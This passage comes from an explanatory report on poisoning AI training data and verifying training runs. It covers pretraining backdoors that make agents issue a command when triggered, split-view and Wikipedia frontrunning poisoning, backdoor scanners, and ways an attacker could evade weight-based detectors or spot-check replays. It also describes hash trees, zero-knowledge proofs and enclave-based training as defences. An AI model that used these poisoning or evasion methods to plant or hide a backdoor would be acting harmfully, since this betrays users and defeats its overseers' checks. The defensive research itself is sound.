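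Some poisoned documents were example conversations in which an assistant issues the command. Others stated, in prose like that of technical documentation, that the command belongs with the trigger. The second kind worked far better, perhaps because the model learned the association as a fact about the world, which later training on clean conversations did not correct.

One trigger was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which that company's own computers would supply. The experimenters gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the command at least once:

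| Parameters | Rare string | Company name in a file path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

These results are for the prose documents after all the later training. Without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did about as well on ordinary tasks as unpoisoned agents. Counting an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 attempts favours the attacker, although a real agent may also meet the trigger many times.

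The attack needed much more poison than the gibberish backdoor, so 250 documents is not a universal figure. A rate of 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents in this experiment. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment doesn't test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as datasets grow.

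A pretraining backdoor can survive clean training, but not all backdoors do. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning about 90 (2%) of the 4,500 examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Clean training on people's preferences between safer and less safe answers then deactivated it. The same type of training left the backdoor of Hu and colleagues almost unchanged. A likely reason is that the training taught the first model to refuse exactly the requests its backdoor had unlocked, but didn't cover the file paths and downloads involved in Hu and colleagues' backdoor.

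### Looking for backdoors

A defender can look for poison in the training data or for a backdoor in the finished model. Hu and colleagues point out that filtering is difficult when so little poison is needed, because a filter has to catch nearly all of it. Their poisoned documents are also written as prose, without the odd strings and conversation formats that a filter might search for. They recommend checking an agent's commands before they run.

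Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner examines the finished model. It relies on language models memorising some of their training data, which means a poisoned model may reproduce its own trigger when generating text freely. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

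Backdoors without a fixed trigger phrase are harder to find this way. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, however the user expresses it. Only one of 512 freely generated texts had anything to do with the backdoor. The experiment tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner but not the complete scanner.

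Many tests involve simpler backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes testing 122 language models with BAIT, a scanner that tries to reconstruct the attacker's chosen response. About half the models had backdoors, a much higher share than a defender would normally expect. A typical backdoor linked one fixed phrase to one fixed response.

Other researchers look at a model's internal activity while it runs. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features separated prompts with a trigger from normal prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. However, the researchers already knew the triggers, and the features that detected a trigger did not always control the resulting behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers of internal activity, without information about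 the trigger, have also detected when a model was about to misbehave, though researchers had deliberately trained those models to have backdoors.

A fourth approach examines the model's weights without running it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found that a statistic calculated from the weights alone correctly identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. An attacker who knew about the method could defeat it by keeping the layers it examines out of the poisoned training and filling them with other changes, such as random noise, which reduced recovery to 0 of 16. This requires control of the training run, so the method might still work against a contributor, who can only supply data.

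## Verifying training data with hashes and signatures

Scanners miss some backdoors even with full access to the finished model, so it is safer to keep poison out of the training run. Signed hashes help by exposing any change an attacker makes to the data after approval.

### Building and checking a hash tree

The simplest fingerprint is a single hash of the whole dataset, but then nobody can check one record without reading all of them. A list with one hash per record avoids this. For a million records, though, the list is 32 megabytes, and anyone checking a single record needs an authentic copy of all of it. With a *hash tree*, they need an authentic copy of only one 32-byte value.

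Suppose the dataset has four emails. The approver hashes each one together with its label and its position in the dataset, which gives $h_1$ to $h_4$. The approver then joins neighbouring hashes end to end, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one value is left:

$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \,|\, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \,|\, h_4), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{12} \,|\, h_{34})$$

The approver signs this last value, the *root*.

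To check the third email, a trainer needs the email, the *sibling* hashes $h_4$ and $h_{12}$, and the signed root. The trainer computes $h_3$ from the email, combines it with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, and combines that with $h_{12}$. If the result equals the root, the email is the one the approver signed. If someone has changed its label from "spam" to "legitimate", every value from $h_3$ upward changes. An untrusted server can supply the siblings, because nobody can feasibly find false ones that lead from an altered email to the correct root.

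Each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below. Since $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million, checking one record among a million takes 20 sibling hashes, or 640 bytes. Checking one among a billion takes 30. Berghoff points out that joining four hashes at a time instead of two cuts the number of intermediate values to store to about a third. But checking one record among a million then takes 30 sibling hashes, three at each of ten levels.

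Checking records one at a time shows that each belongs to the approved dataset, but not that the trainer used the whole dataset. In the threshold example, deleting 50 genuine points moved the threshold. Berghoff's scheme also records the size of the dataset so that a trainer can confirm that every position is present. A trainer who reads the whole dataset anyway can instead rebuild the tree and compare the roots.

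The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with US, UK, Australian and New Zealand agencies, recommends a similar routine. Organisations should sign the original data, and whoever revises it should sign the revision. Where feasible, they should keep the data in a signed database that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. A cropped or flipped copy of an image goes in as a new entry, with a note of the change. Trainers should check the database again at the start of each training run and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the database.

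### Split-view poisoning

Hashes are especially useful against the attack mentioned earlier, in which someone buys domains that a web dataset links to. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million web addresses of images, each with a caption. Publishers often can't distribute the images themselves because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Users may download the images years later, after some of the domains have expired.

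*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) called this attack *split-view poisoning*, because the publisher saw one image and the user receives another. The attacker can't change the captions but can choose domains whose images already have useful ones.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimates that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on which of the ten datasets in the study they targeted. (A table in the paper gives slightly lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.61%.) To test whether so little poison could matter, the researchers trained an image model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 images (0.00025%). The model misclassified the attacker's chosen image 60% of the time. In a second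 test, the poison made the model label a chosen image as not safe for work more than 90% of the time.

The attack affects only people who download the images after an attacker buys the domain. To see how many people were still downloading them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. New datasets are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release in August 2022, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for $1,000.

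The researchers also looked for signs that someone had carried out the attack and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who had replaced the images with an advertisement.

To stop the attack, the publisher adds a hash of each image to the list, and the download program discards any image that doesn't match. The new owner of a domain can then remove images from the dataset but can't replace them. This works only if the publisher hashes the images themselves and the download program checks the hashes. Two of the ten datasets already had image hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. The publisher of LAION-5B had released hashes of only the addresses and captions, which did not protect the images.

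After Carlini and colleagues warned the publishers, six datasets gained SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged. Three datasets lacked hashes even though they came out after the first version of the researchers' paper. In 2026, the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* still listed expired domains as a risk to large datasets.

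Adoption may have been slow partly because exact hashes also reject harmless changes, such as a website resizing its pictures. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million images from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Checking hashes would therefore have removed 62% of the available images, almost certainly with no security benefit in most cases.

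Checking images with a *perceptual hash*, which stays the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of them. But this isn't secure, because an attacker can design a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

Users also have to trust the publisher to give everyone the same list. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of the addresses, captions and hashes, like the logs that browsers use to detect fraudulent website certificates. A publisher that gave one user a different list would then risk detection.

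### Poison that arrives before the hash

A hash can't expose poison that was in the data before the hash was computed. Wikipedia's operators, for example, publish a snapshot of the whole encyclopedia twice a month, and developers train language models on these snapshots instead of the live site. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, so in *frontrunning poisoning* the attacker edits a page just before the snapshot program copies it. Editors may soon reverse the change on the live site, but the snapshot keeps it. If Wikipedia signs the snapshot, every user's copy will pass the check with the poison in it.

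The timing is fairly easy to predict. The program copies articles in order of their ID numbers, at much the same pace each time. For article $i$, the attacker can estimate the copying time $t_i$ from the previous snapshot:

$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here $t_0$ is the start time of the new snapshot, which Wikipedia announces on a public page. If the program reached an article seven hours into the last snapshot, it will probably do so again.

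Carlini and colleagues found that such predictions were usually right to within about half an hour, with roughly another half-hour of uncertainty about the true copying time. About 32% of reversals take longer than an hour. From the full distributions, they estimated that an attacker could get poison into 6.5% of English articles. Across 35 other languages, the median was 8.2% and the maximum was 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on abusive users to stop anyone from poisoning so many pages. An attacker who needs only a few hundred pages would have a much better chance.

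The remedies all have to work before anyone computes the hash. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours. If editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch a bad edit, the snapshot would miss a randomly timed one about 90% of the time, unless the attacker kept restoring it. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that editors reverse 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's delay would remove four-fifths of the vandalism that a five-minute delay lets through. Neither remedy works against an edit that looks correct to human readers.

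The NSA and its partners recommend the same measures for Wikipedia. They are more pessimistic about general web crawls, which have no trusted original to hash and no editors to check changes. They suggest accepting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different sites, and they advise organisations that can't check the data properly to avoid web-crawled datasets for now.

An attacker may not even need good timing, because a malicious comment on a web page becomes part of the original data when a crawler copies the page. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training.

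Computing hashes earlier would leave attackers less time to tamper with the data. Berghoff suggests protecting data from the moment a sensor records it through every stage of processing, so that nobody can slip in extra examples. This suits a company that owns its cameras better than one that collects text from strangers. But Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) write in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that such methods can show that a weather report came from a particular website, though not that the report was correct.

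### Replaying the training run

So far, the checks apply to the data and not to the model. Companies often list their software's components in SPDX or CycloneDX, two standard formats that can include file hashes. But *TAIBOM* (2025) notes that SPDX has no structured way to track versions of a dataset, and CycloneDX has no systematic way to link a dataset to a particular model. Even a signed statement linking a dataset to a model would depend on the trainer's honesty, because a dishonest trainer could sign it and train on different data.

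Berghoff, of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), proposed in 2020 that trainers keep a log detailed enough for someone else to repeat the run. The log contains the network's design, the settings and random seeds, the starting weights, a numbered hash of every training example, and the numbers of the examples used at each step. The trainer puts these into a hash tree and signs the root. A verifier checks the signature and the hashes, then repeats the training and compares the final weights. If the host secretly added ten false points, repeating the training on the declared data will produce a different model.

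This assumes that the same inputs always produce the same weights. Because of the rounding differences described at the start, the verifier must either make the hardware do its sums in a fixed order or accept small discrepancies, which a dishonest trainer could exploit. The verifier also needs as much computing power as the trainer, along with all the data, which the trainer may want to keep secret.

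Berghoff therefore also describes a cheaper version. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, which divides the run into $m$ segments, and signs the root of a tree that covers all of them. Only then does the verifier choose $v$ segments at random and replay those. If the trainer has tampered with $a$ segments, the probability that every check misses them is

$$p = \prod_{i=0}^{v-1}\left(1 - \frac{a}{m-i}\right) \approx e^{-av/m}$$

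Each factor is the chance that the next check lands on an honest segment, given that all the earlier ones did. With 2,500 segments, 50 checks and five tampered segments, the approximation gives $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905, and the exact value is 0.904. The trainer would get away with it nine times out of ten. Catching tampering reliably takes many more checks, unless the trainer has tampered with a large part of the run:

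| Tampered segments out of 2,500 | Chance of escaping 50 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 2,375 |
| 5 | 90% | 1,126 |
| 50 | 36% | 144 |

Berghoff notes that an attacker who tampers with very few segments can add only a little poison, which may not be enough to work. This is not very reassuring for large language models. The 250 documents that backdoored Souly and colleagues' largest model contained only about 420,000 of its 260 billion training tokens. If that run had 2,500 segments, each would contain 104 million tokens, so all the poison would fit into less than half a per cent of one segment. Packing the poison together might make it less effective, as it did in another of Souly and colleagues' experiments, but a single segment has room for much more poison.

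A dishonest trainer can also lie about the number of steps in a segment, for example by logging an ordinary segment after running many extra steps on poisoned data. Only replaying that segment would reveal the lie. The verifier could focus on segments where the weights changed unusually much, but the trainer could then falsify the neighbouring checkpoints to spread the change over several segments.

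Saving checkpoints also takes a lot of storage. For a network with about 134 million weights, Berghoff estimates up to 1 gigabyte per checkpoint, including the hashes, or twice that for training methods that keep extra information about each weight. At 32 bits per weight, a model with 13 billion parameters needs 52 gigabytes per checkpoint for the weights alone. Saving 2,500 checkpoints of that size would take 130 terabytes.

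### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Cryptographers have developed a way to check every training step without repeating any. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines a proof of training as one that shows a party trained a model correctly on a committed dataset, while keeping both the model and the data secret. The trainer commits to a dataset by publishing a fingerprint of it, such as the root of a hash tree, and so can't switch to another dataset later.

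The trainer first rewrites the training run as equations in whole numbers. In the SGD example at the start, each step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate $m$ a tenth of the way towards the mean $\bar{x}$ of the lower class. As an equation, this is

$$10\,m_{\text{new}} = 9\,m_{\text{old}} + \bar{x}$$

Measured in tenths, $m$ starts at −10. With the ten false points, $\bar{x}$ is 0 and $m$ moves to −9, so both sides of the equation equal −90. But a host who has committed to the clean data must use $\bar{x} = -10$, which makes the right-hand side −100, so the host can't justify the move to −9.

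A neural network produces billions of such equations. To spare the verifier from checking them one by one, many proofs use the *sumcheck protocol*, which reduces a claim about a sum of $2^n$ terms to $n$ short rounds of questions. A sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random number that the prover can't predict, so a false claim is almost certain to lead to a contradiction.

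The prover still has to process every term, which is why the method takes so much computation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that graphics chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, while some proof systems use whole numbers about 256 bits long. The prover must also account for every intermediate value, so one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model requires allocating about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. This fits on a single chip only because the program handles one layer at a time.

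*zkDL* (2023) introduced what its developers called the first zero-knowledge proof for deep-learning training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image classifier that is small by current standards.

For large language models, researchers have mainly worked on proofs for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Xia and colleagues report that proving one LoRA step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps on one chip would take two to four weeks. Several chips could share the work by using *zkDL*'s method of combining proofs for different steps.

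Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, report 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four chips, and less than 0.2 seconds to verify the final proof. According to Xia and colleagues, the paper doesn't give the size of the model, so it is hard to tell how much of an improvement this is. Akgül's team also replaced the usual floating-point arithmetic with an approximation that is easier to prove, which raised the model's perplexity by 2–3%.

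Some methods need less computation but prove less. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that prove only a random sample of the training steps, so a trainer who tampers with very few steps will probably go undetected, as with Berghoff's samples. Liang and colleagues' method checks only the finished model. The trainer commits to the model, an auditor chooses test examples, and the trainer proves how well the model does on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the operations they measured took 131 seconds to prove, regardless of how long training took. But the proof doesn't show which data the trainer used, and a backdoored model would pass unless the auditor happened to include the trigger in the test examples.

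Proving a complete pretraining run of a leading model is not yet feasible. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that this is a limitation of current methods, not a fundamental one. They propose building hash trees of intermediate results during training and proving the actual floating-point calculations. They expect it to take about three years to produce a working demonstration that slows training by less than 10%, but they list thirteen unsolved problems.

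### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) returns to spot checks but runs them during training, which avoids storing thousands of checkpoints. At every step, a program on the trainer's machine adds a signed record to a chain. Each record includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove or reorder records unnoticed. Each record also includes a hash of the batch and short summaries (*sketches*) of the weights before and after the step.

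The program makes a sketch by multiplying each table of weights by a fixed table with fewer columns and hashing the result. The sketch after one step must match the sketch before the next, which makes it hard to change the weights between steps without recording it. Liu and Sharma prove that any change that leaves the sketch the same must alter more than a few weights, so spot checks are more likely to find it.

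The program replays about 1% of the steps. It uses a secret key, which the trainer isn't supposed to know, to decide whether to replay a step, and it decides only after the trainer has committed to the result. A trainer who abandons a run fails the verification, so they can't keep restarting until the checks happen to miss the tampering.

In tests with a 2-billion-parameter language model on two chips, the method increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. It detected added, removed and substituted data about as often as the theory predicted, and almost always when the tampering was extensive enough for a typical poisoning attack. Liu and Sharma compared it with the statistical method of Choi and colleagues, which relies on models briefly memorising the examples they have just seen. The statistical method can show that a trainer used the declared data, but it often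 misses the undeclared additions that a poisoning attacker would make.

These tests spread the tampering evenly over the run. If replaying a tampered step always exposes it, $k$ such steps all go undetected with probability about $0.99^k$. That is 8% for 250 steps and 90% for ten. Concentrating the poison in fewer steps would therefore help an attacker here too, provided the model still learned the backdoor.

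The methods also differ in what the verifier has to trust:

| Method | Reported or estimated cost | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Full replay | A second training run | That the run is exactly repeatable |
| Replay of 50 segments out of 2,500 | 2% of a training run, plus storage for the checkpoints | The same, and that tampering isn't confined to a few segments |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | About 1,000 times the computation, for LoRA | The cryptography and the software that implements it |
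| Training Witnesses | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | That the trainer can't alter the checking program or extract its keys, and that tampering isn't confined to a few steps |

Xia and colleagues also mention having several providers run the same computation and replaying the disputed part if their results differ. This works if at least one provider is honest, but it multiplies the amount of computation by the number of providers.

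Training Witnesses needs little computation largely because it assumes that its checking program is secure. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code so that the trainer can't easily understand or change it, and they call its security an engineering assumption. A host can study the program for as long as they like. Liu and Sharma's more secure alternative is to run the program in a virtual machine that produces a cryptographic proof of its own work, but this brings back some of the computation that proving requires. An enclave would instead protect the program with hardware.

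## Running training inside an enclave

In an enclave, the processor stops everything else on the machine, including the operating system, from accessing a program's memory, and signs a statement identifying the program. If the whole training run fits inside the enclave, nobody has to replay its steps or prove mathematically that they were done correctly.

### Intel SGX

Most early research on enclave training used Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a set of processor instructions that arrived with Skylake chips. *Intel SGX Explained*, by Costan and Devadas, says SGX aims to provide integrity and confidentiality on a computer where all the privileged software may be malicious. Privileged software, which includes the core of the operating system and the *hypervisor* that runs virtual machines, normally controls every other program.

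The processor encrypts an enclave's code and data before they leave the chip for main memory. Unencrypted values exist only in the chip's registers and caches, according to *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (Kisand and Randmets, 2025). If someone alters the encrypted memory or replaces it with an older copy, the processor detects the change when it next reads that memory, and the machine hangs until somebody restarts it. Newer Intel processors use a different encryption method that still protects memory integrity against malicious software but not against some hardware attacks, such as replaying old contents.

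Protected memory is of little use if the host chose what went into it. When an enclave starts, the processor computes a *measurement*, a cryptographic hash of the initial code and data. Suppose that before the training program for the midpoint classifier is loaded into an enclave, the host adds a line that inserts ten false points. The processor will protect the altered program just as well as the original, but the measurement will be different.

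The user learns the measurement through *remote attestation*. The hardware signs a report that contains it, and the user checks the signature with Intel's attestation service or a local library. The check also shows the hardware's version and security patches. The user then compares the measurement with the expected one, which they can usually know only if the code is public and they or someone they trust has read it.

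An enclave can add a small amount of its own data to the report, such as its half of a key exchange. Completing the exchange gives the user an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave they have just checked, so the host can carry the messages but can't read them or change them unnoticed. The user sends the key that decrypts the training data only after this channel is set up, so a host that loaded a different program has only encrypted files.

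The measurement covers only the enclave's initial contents, and a training set is normally loaded later. The program must therefore hash the data and put the result in a report, or check the data against a hash or public key in those contents. Otherwise attestation shows that the right program ran, but not what it trained on.

All of this depends on Intel being trustworthy. Kisand and Randmets assume that the hardware has no back doors and that Intel behaves honestly during attestation. Outsiders can't confirm that the hardware is sound, because they can see almost nothing of what is inside the chips. The user also has to assume that the enclave's program has no exploitable mistakes and that nobody can access the values inside the chip. The threat models of most training systems described below exclude some hardware attacks, and many also exclude *side channels*, which leak information through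 things like timing.

### What the host still controls

An SGX enclave can't open a file or a network connection by itself. Its requests go through the unprotected part of the application to the operating system, and either of them can return a false answer. *Efficient Deep Learning on Multi-Source Private Data* (Hynes, Cheng and Song, 2018) assumes a host that can falsify the time and incoming network data, observe interruptions, and run or rerun the program on any schedule.

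| Controlled by the host | What the host can do | Available protection |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Alter, delete or withhold files, or restore old versions | Cryptographic checks expose alterations, but detecting an old version takes a counter or a hash kept elsewhere |
| Network | Delay, drop or redirect messages, and start extra copies of an enclave | Encrypted channels, and a random number that identifies one particular copy |
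| Threads | Decide when each one runs, pause it, or refuse to run it | The user can notice that the work has stopped but can't force it to continue |

SGX includes *sealing*, which encrypts stored data with a key that only the same enclave on the same processor can derive. Sealing alone doesn't reveal whether the host has swapped in an older sealed file, because the older file is still valid. *Chiron* (Hunt, Song and colleagues, 2018) deals with this for finished models by having the user attach the expected model's hash to every query. The enclave refuses to answer if the host has loaded an older model.

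Extra copies are a problem because two enclaves running the same program have the same measurement. In Chiron, several training enclaves each work on part of the data and exchange weights through another enclave, the *parameter server*. A host could start two parameter servers and secretly split the training enclaves between them. To prevent this, each parameter server generates a random number and sends it to its training enclaves, and the user checks that all the training enclaves return the same number before uploading any data.

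The host also decides when to run each thread, a part of a program that the operating system schedules separately. Hunt and colleagues rely on the host to time the exchanges of weights, and consider this safe because a host who can't see the data can't choose a schedule that reveals it. That argument is about secrecy and leaves open whether the schedule could change the model.

### From the disk to a gradient update

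*Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which several organisations train a model together, each with its own private data. Suppose one of them is a hospital contributing a scan. The hospital encrypts the scan with AES-GCM, a standard method that also produces an *authentication tag*, a short value that nobody can feasibly compute without the key. It uploads the encrypted scan and its tag, and the host stores them on an ordinary disk.

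Once the hospital has attested the enclave, it sends the key through the encrypted channel. When the training program needs the scan, the host reads the file from the disk and passes it to the enclave. The enclave recomputes the tag and compares it with the one in the file. If the host has altered the scan, the tags will almost certainly differ and the enclave will discard the scan. A scan that the host has invented will fail too, because the host doesn't have the key. The participants in CalTrain don't keep their labels secret, so the tag needs to cover the label as well, which AES-GCM allows. Otherwise the host could relabel the scan.

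If the tag is correct, the enclave decrypts the scan into protected memory. It may rotate, flip or distort the image to add variety, using random numbers from the processor's generator so the host can't choose them. The scan then joins a minibatch, and the program updates the weights by SGD as usual.

If the whole network is inside the enclave, the scan, the gradients and the old and new weights stay in protected memory throughout training. The host could still swap the finished model for another, so Chiron's enclave sends the user a hash of the model before storing it.

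An authentication tag proves less than a signed hash tree. It shows that the scan came from someone with the hospital's key, but not that anybody approved the scan for this training set or that no records are missing. To check that it is training on exactly the approved dataset, the enclave also needs the tree's signed root and the number of records.

CalTrain keeps only part of the network inside the enclave. SGX processors at the time had 128 megabytes of protected memory, and enclaves couldn't use a GPU. Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues therefore put the first few layers in the enclave and ran the rest outside. In an 18-layer test network, some outputs of the first three layers still resembled the original images, but those of later layers didn't. Keeping four layers inside was enough to hide the images and made training 8.1% slower. But this split wouldn't stop a host from poisoning the model,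 because the host could directly change the weights of the layers outside the enclave or falsify the error signals those layers send back into it.

Hynes and colleagues' system, Myelin, ran the whole training computation inside the enclave. One pass through 50,000 small photographs took 6.68 minutes, about 9% longer than the 6.12 minutes it took on the same kind of processor without an enclave. Neither run used a GPU, which would have been much faster.

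### Whom each system distrusts

All these systems treat the host as untrusted, but they differ in which other parties they treat that way. *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes an early design that lets several data owners train a shared model without showing each other their data. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024) presents Citadel++, which is also designed to protect against a malicious model owner whose training code nobody else can read.

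| System | Whom it guards against besides the host | Approach to poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Ohrimenko and colleagues (2016) | Other data owners | Concentrates on secrecy |
| Chiron (2018) | The service provider, whose code is secret | Leaves the user to test the finished model |
| Myelin (2018) | Other data providers and the model's buyer | Assumes that everyone supplies honest data |
| CalTrain (2018) | Other participants, including malicious ones | Rejects data from outsiders and helps trace bad examples afterwards |
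| Citadel++ (2024) | Other dataset owners, the model owner and the service operator | Accepts only the datasets that the parties have agreed on |

Ohrimenko and colleagues concentrated on a leak that encryption doesn't prevent. The host can't read an enclave's memory, but it can see which parts the program uses, and those may depend on the data. A program that looks up one entry in a large table, for example, may reveal which entry it needed. Their *data-oblivious* algorithms use memory in the same pattern whatever the data contains, for instance by reading the whole table every time. Hynes and colleagues built on these algorithms and added *differential privacy*, which uses random noise to limit what a model can reveal about any one training example. They explicitly excluded poisoning from their threat model.

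In Chiron, the service provider wants to hide its model and training method from the user, and attestation can't reassure users about code they aren't allowed to read. Hunt and colleagues therefore put the provider's code in a *sandbox*, a program that restricts what other code can do, and the enclave attests to the sandbox instead. The provider's code can read the data, design a model and feed batches to a standard training library, but it can't send anything out. Even the exchanges of weights have a fixed size and schedule, so the code can't use their size or timing to leak data.

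Chiron's sandbox keeps the data secret but doesn't make the provider train honestly. Hunt and colleagues accept that a provider could skip the training or produce an inaccurate model, and they expect users to test the result on data they have held back. The BadNets backdoor was designed to pass that check. Chiron also lets the provider's code transform the images before training, and this code could apparently add a trigger to some of them. A user who attests the enclave verifies the sandbox and the training library, but not the code that prepares the batches.

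CalTrain's threat model includes poisoning. A participant may deliberately send poisoned examples, mislabel some by accident, or have a compromised computer. Authentication doesn't help in these cases because the data arrives with a valid key. Encryption makes the problem worse because only the participant who owns the data can inspect it.

Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues therefore use a separate enclave after training to record each training example's label, contributor, cryptographic hash and *fingerprint*. The fingerprint is the list of features that the trained network computes for the example just before its output layer, so similar examples have similar fingerprints. If the model later misclassifies an input, the user computes the input's fingerprint and searches for the closest ones among training examples with the label that the model wrongly gave. The contributors of those examples then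 have to hand over the originals, and the hashes show whether these are the right ones.

To test this, the researchers used a face-recognition model with a backdoor that made it identify anyone as the actor A. J. Buckley if a trigger was stamped on the photograph. For a stamped photograph of the director Ridley Scott, the nine closest training examples were all poisoned. For one of the actress Eleanor Tomlinson, the nine closest included three women's faces that the original dataset had mislabelled as Buckley. The researchers then checked the 1,000 images listed under his name and found that 49.7% were of him, 24.3% showed someone else, and the links to the rest no longer worked.

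The fingerprints helped because the researchers already had examples of the model's misbehaviour. An ordinary user of a backdoored model may never see the trigger, and so would have no reason to search. Tracing also depends on the guilty participant agreeing to hand over the data.

Citadel++ controls which datasets enter the run. The data owners encrypt their datasets, and the model owner encrypts the model and the training code. They give the keys and the settings they have agreed on for the session to a key distribution service, which runs in its own protected environment. The service attests each training component and releases the keys only if that component has the right code and settings. It then discards its copies of the keys, so nobody can use the same data for another run without asking the owners again.

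This prevents the operator from secretly adding an eleventh dataset to a session that the parties agreed would have ten, but any of the ten owners can still poison their own dataset before encrypting it. Chen, Dethise and colleagues say that a protected program can check whether datasets are trustworthy and useful, but they cite earlier work for this claim and don't test such a check against poisoning. It would face the same difficulties as the filters described earlier.

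### Confidential virtual machines and GPUs

SGX protects only part of an application, and developers often have to rewrite their software to use it. Newer processors can protect an entire virtual machine, including its operating system, through Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's SEV-SNP. These *confidential virtual machines* can run ordinary training software and use much more memory than an SGX enclave, but the user has to trust far more code. Kisand and Randmets note that a typical TDX machine contains the Linux kernel, many ordinary programs, and third-party libraries, so it has more possible weaknesses and is harder to audit.

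The measurement is also less informative by default. Chen, Dethise and colleagues explain that the attestation report typically covers only the virtual machine's firmware, the small program that starts everything else. Someone could replace the operating system without changing the measurement. Citadel++ addresses this with a chain of hashes. The firmware contains hashes of the operating system's kernel and start-up files, and checks the files against them before loading. The report also includes the hash of a policy, which contains the root of a hash tree over the training software. Changing any part of this chain would change the report or make a later check fail. The policy also removes the usual ways for an administrator to log in, because anyone who logged in after attestation could change the running machine.

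Training a large model also requires a GPU. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode in which it sets up an encrypted connection to the virtual machine and provides its own signed report. The user must check both reports, because a host could otherwise attach an ordinary GPU. In one Citadel++ test on a 12-layer language model, moving the gradient calculations from the processor to a protected H100 cut their running time by 94%.

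### PAL\*M and data that stays on disk

Even a confidential virtual machine may not have enough memory for a language model's training set. The training software usually leaves the data on disk and fetches each record when it needs it, in random order. If the program hashes the whole dataset before training, the host can supply the approved records during hashing and poisoned ones during training.

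Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, present a system that solves this problem on Intel TDX and an H100. PAL\*M hashes every record at the moment training uses it. An ordinary hash of all the records in sequence would come out differently for every random order, so there would be no single expected value to compare it with. PAL\*M instead uses a *multiset hash*, which depends on which records the program read and how often, but not on their order:

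$$\text{MSH} = \prod_{b} h(b)^{M_b} \pmod q$$

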